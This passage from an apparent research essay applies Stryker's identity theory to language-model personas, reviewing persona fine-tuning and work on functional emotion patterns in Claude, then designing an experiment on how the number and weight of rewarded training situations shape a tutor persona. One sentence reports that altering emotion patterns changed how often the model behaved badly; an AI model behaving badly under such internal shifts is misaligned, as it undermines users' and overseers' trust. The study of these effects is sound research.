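The persona in these studies was always some version of the helpful assistant, which developers have usually reinforced before the experiment begins. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) offer a way to avoid this problem in *Open Character Training*. They fine-tuned three open models to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They wanted to give researchers an open method for shaping an assistant's character, so they had no reason to vary the number or weight of situations, which a test of Stryker's argument would require.

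They report that the method shapes a persona more effectively than system prompts or direct changes to the model's internal activity. They also tracked the personas through revealed preferences, which are inferred from a model's choices rather than its descriptions of itself. This is a better way to measure salience than asking for self-descriptions, which is closer to measuring prominence. The method also allows researchers to start with a persona that the model doesn't already favour, and to compare several personas trained in the same way.

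### Emotion and the assistant

The weight that training gives a situation takes the place of affective commitment in the formula, but it involves no emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions, which sounds much closer to affective commitment. They wanted to find out what these patterns do, not whether emotion makes an identity salient. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of their work, reports that they found 171 of these patterns, for states such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. The patterns track the emotional tone of a conversation and affect what the model writes. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

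*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The patterns for the current speaker also overlap with those the researchers found using third-person stories. This suggests that the model uses many of the same patterns to represent frustration in the assistant, a user or a character in a novel. If so, the emotions belong to whichever character the text is about, and they give the model no particular tie to the assistant.

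Changing the patterns altered the model's preferences and how often it behaved badly. The patterns may therefore also affect which persona appears, but that effect would still differ from affective commitment. An irritable father may snap at his children, but his mood doesn't change what he would lose by ceasing to be a father.

Another objection in the critique is that the Anthropic work is based on a narrow idea of emotions, because they do more than sort situations and shape outputs. This is especially important here because a father who would miss his children may arrange his whole week around seeing them, and this lasting influence could make his identity as a father salient in other settings.

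Researchers could test whether emotion during training makes a persona more prevalent by training two copies of a model to act as a tutor, with the same tasks and scores. They would strengthen the pattern for affection in only one copy during its lessons. If that copy later acted as the tutor more often, after the pattern had returned to its normal strength, the emotion would have made the persona more prevalent. Otherwise, the weight of a situation remains the only available stand-in for affective commitment.

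### Separating number from weight

An experiment could separate the number of situations from their weight by giving every copy of a model the same conversations and changing only when the persona is rewarded. Suppose researchers prepare 8,000 practice conversations covering 18 kinds of task. Two kinds are common, with 2,000 conversations each, and 16 are rare, with 250 each, so common and rare tasks each make up half of the training.

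In the narrow copies, using the patient tutor persona raises the score for a correct answer only in the two common tasks. A correct answer there earns 1 point in the tutor's voice and 0.6 in any other, so the share of success lost without the tutor is 0.4. In the broad copies, the same scoring applies only to the 16 rare tasks. In the remaining tasks, all correct answers earn the same score. Each copy, narrow or broad, therefore has 4,000 conversations in which the tutor's voice earns a higher score.

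The researchers change the weight by multiplying each conversation's effect on the model. In the light copies, conversations where the tutor pays count for 0.5 and the others count for 1.5. In the heavy copies, these weights are reversed. The total training weight is 8,000 for both. A control copy gets the same conversations, all with a weight of 1, but the tutor's voice never affects its score.

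| Copy | Tasks where the tutor pays | Conversations in each | Weight of each conversation | Interactional measure | Weighted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and light | 2 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Broad and light | 16 | 250 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Narrow and heavy | 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Broad and heavy | 16 | 250 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interactional measure is the number of tasks multiplied by 0.4. The weighted measure also multiplies each task by its total weight, in thousands of conversations. Moving from narrow to broad raises the interactional measure eightfold without changing the weighted one. Moving from light to heavy triples only the weighted measure.

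The copies should also write in the tutor's voice equally often during training. Otherwise, the copies rewarded for using that voice would soon get more practice with it, and the effect of reward would again be hard to separate from the effect of practice. To keep practice equal, the researchers could instruct the model to use the tutor's voice for half of its answers to each question, then leave that instruction out when they update the weights.

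After training, the researchers would give each copy requests unlike any of the 18 tasks, such as planning a holiday or writing to a landlord, without mentioning a tutor. People who didn't know which copy had produced an answer would judge whether it sounded like a tutor. A new request is more likely to resemble one of 16 tasks than one of two, so the researchers would also need to compare requests that were equally similar to the tasks where acting as a tutor had been rewarded. They should repeat the experiment with different tasks in the common and rare groups, and with other personas, in case the results arose because a patient answer suits requests like holiday planning.

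The next step would be to train every copy further on conversations that reward a plain voice and measure how quickly the tutor persona disappears. The copies would start from different levels, so percentages would be misleading and odds would be a better measure. An update that makes tutor answers half as likely relative to plain ones halves the odds wherever they start. A fall from 80 to 50 percent and a fall from 50 to 20 percent both divide the odds by four, so they show equal resistance.

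If Stryker's argument applies to models, the tutor should appear more often and last longer in all four copies where it was rewarded than in the control. Both effects should be stronger in the broad copies than in the narrow ones, and in the heavy copies than in the light ones. Comparing the sizes of these two differences would show whether number or weight matters more, at least over the range the experiment covered.

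If weight mattered and number didn't, nothing would correspond to interactional commitment. The effect of weight would also be hard to distinguish from the effect of more training, because extra weight acts much like repetition. A difference between the broad and narrow copies would be more informative, since the amount of training couldn't explain it.

The analogy would be weakened most if the tutor persona became common in the tasks where it was rewarded but was no more common than in the control on new requests. The model would then have learned when a patient voice is rewarded, without becoming more likely to adopt the persona in other situations. If the copy trained on many heavily weighted situations also lost the persona as quickly as the copy trained on a few lightly weighted ones, neither the number nor the weight of the situations would have the effect that Stryker attributes to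 commitment.
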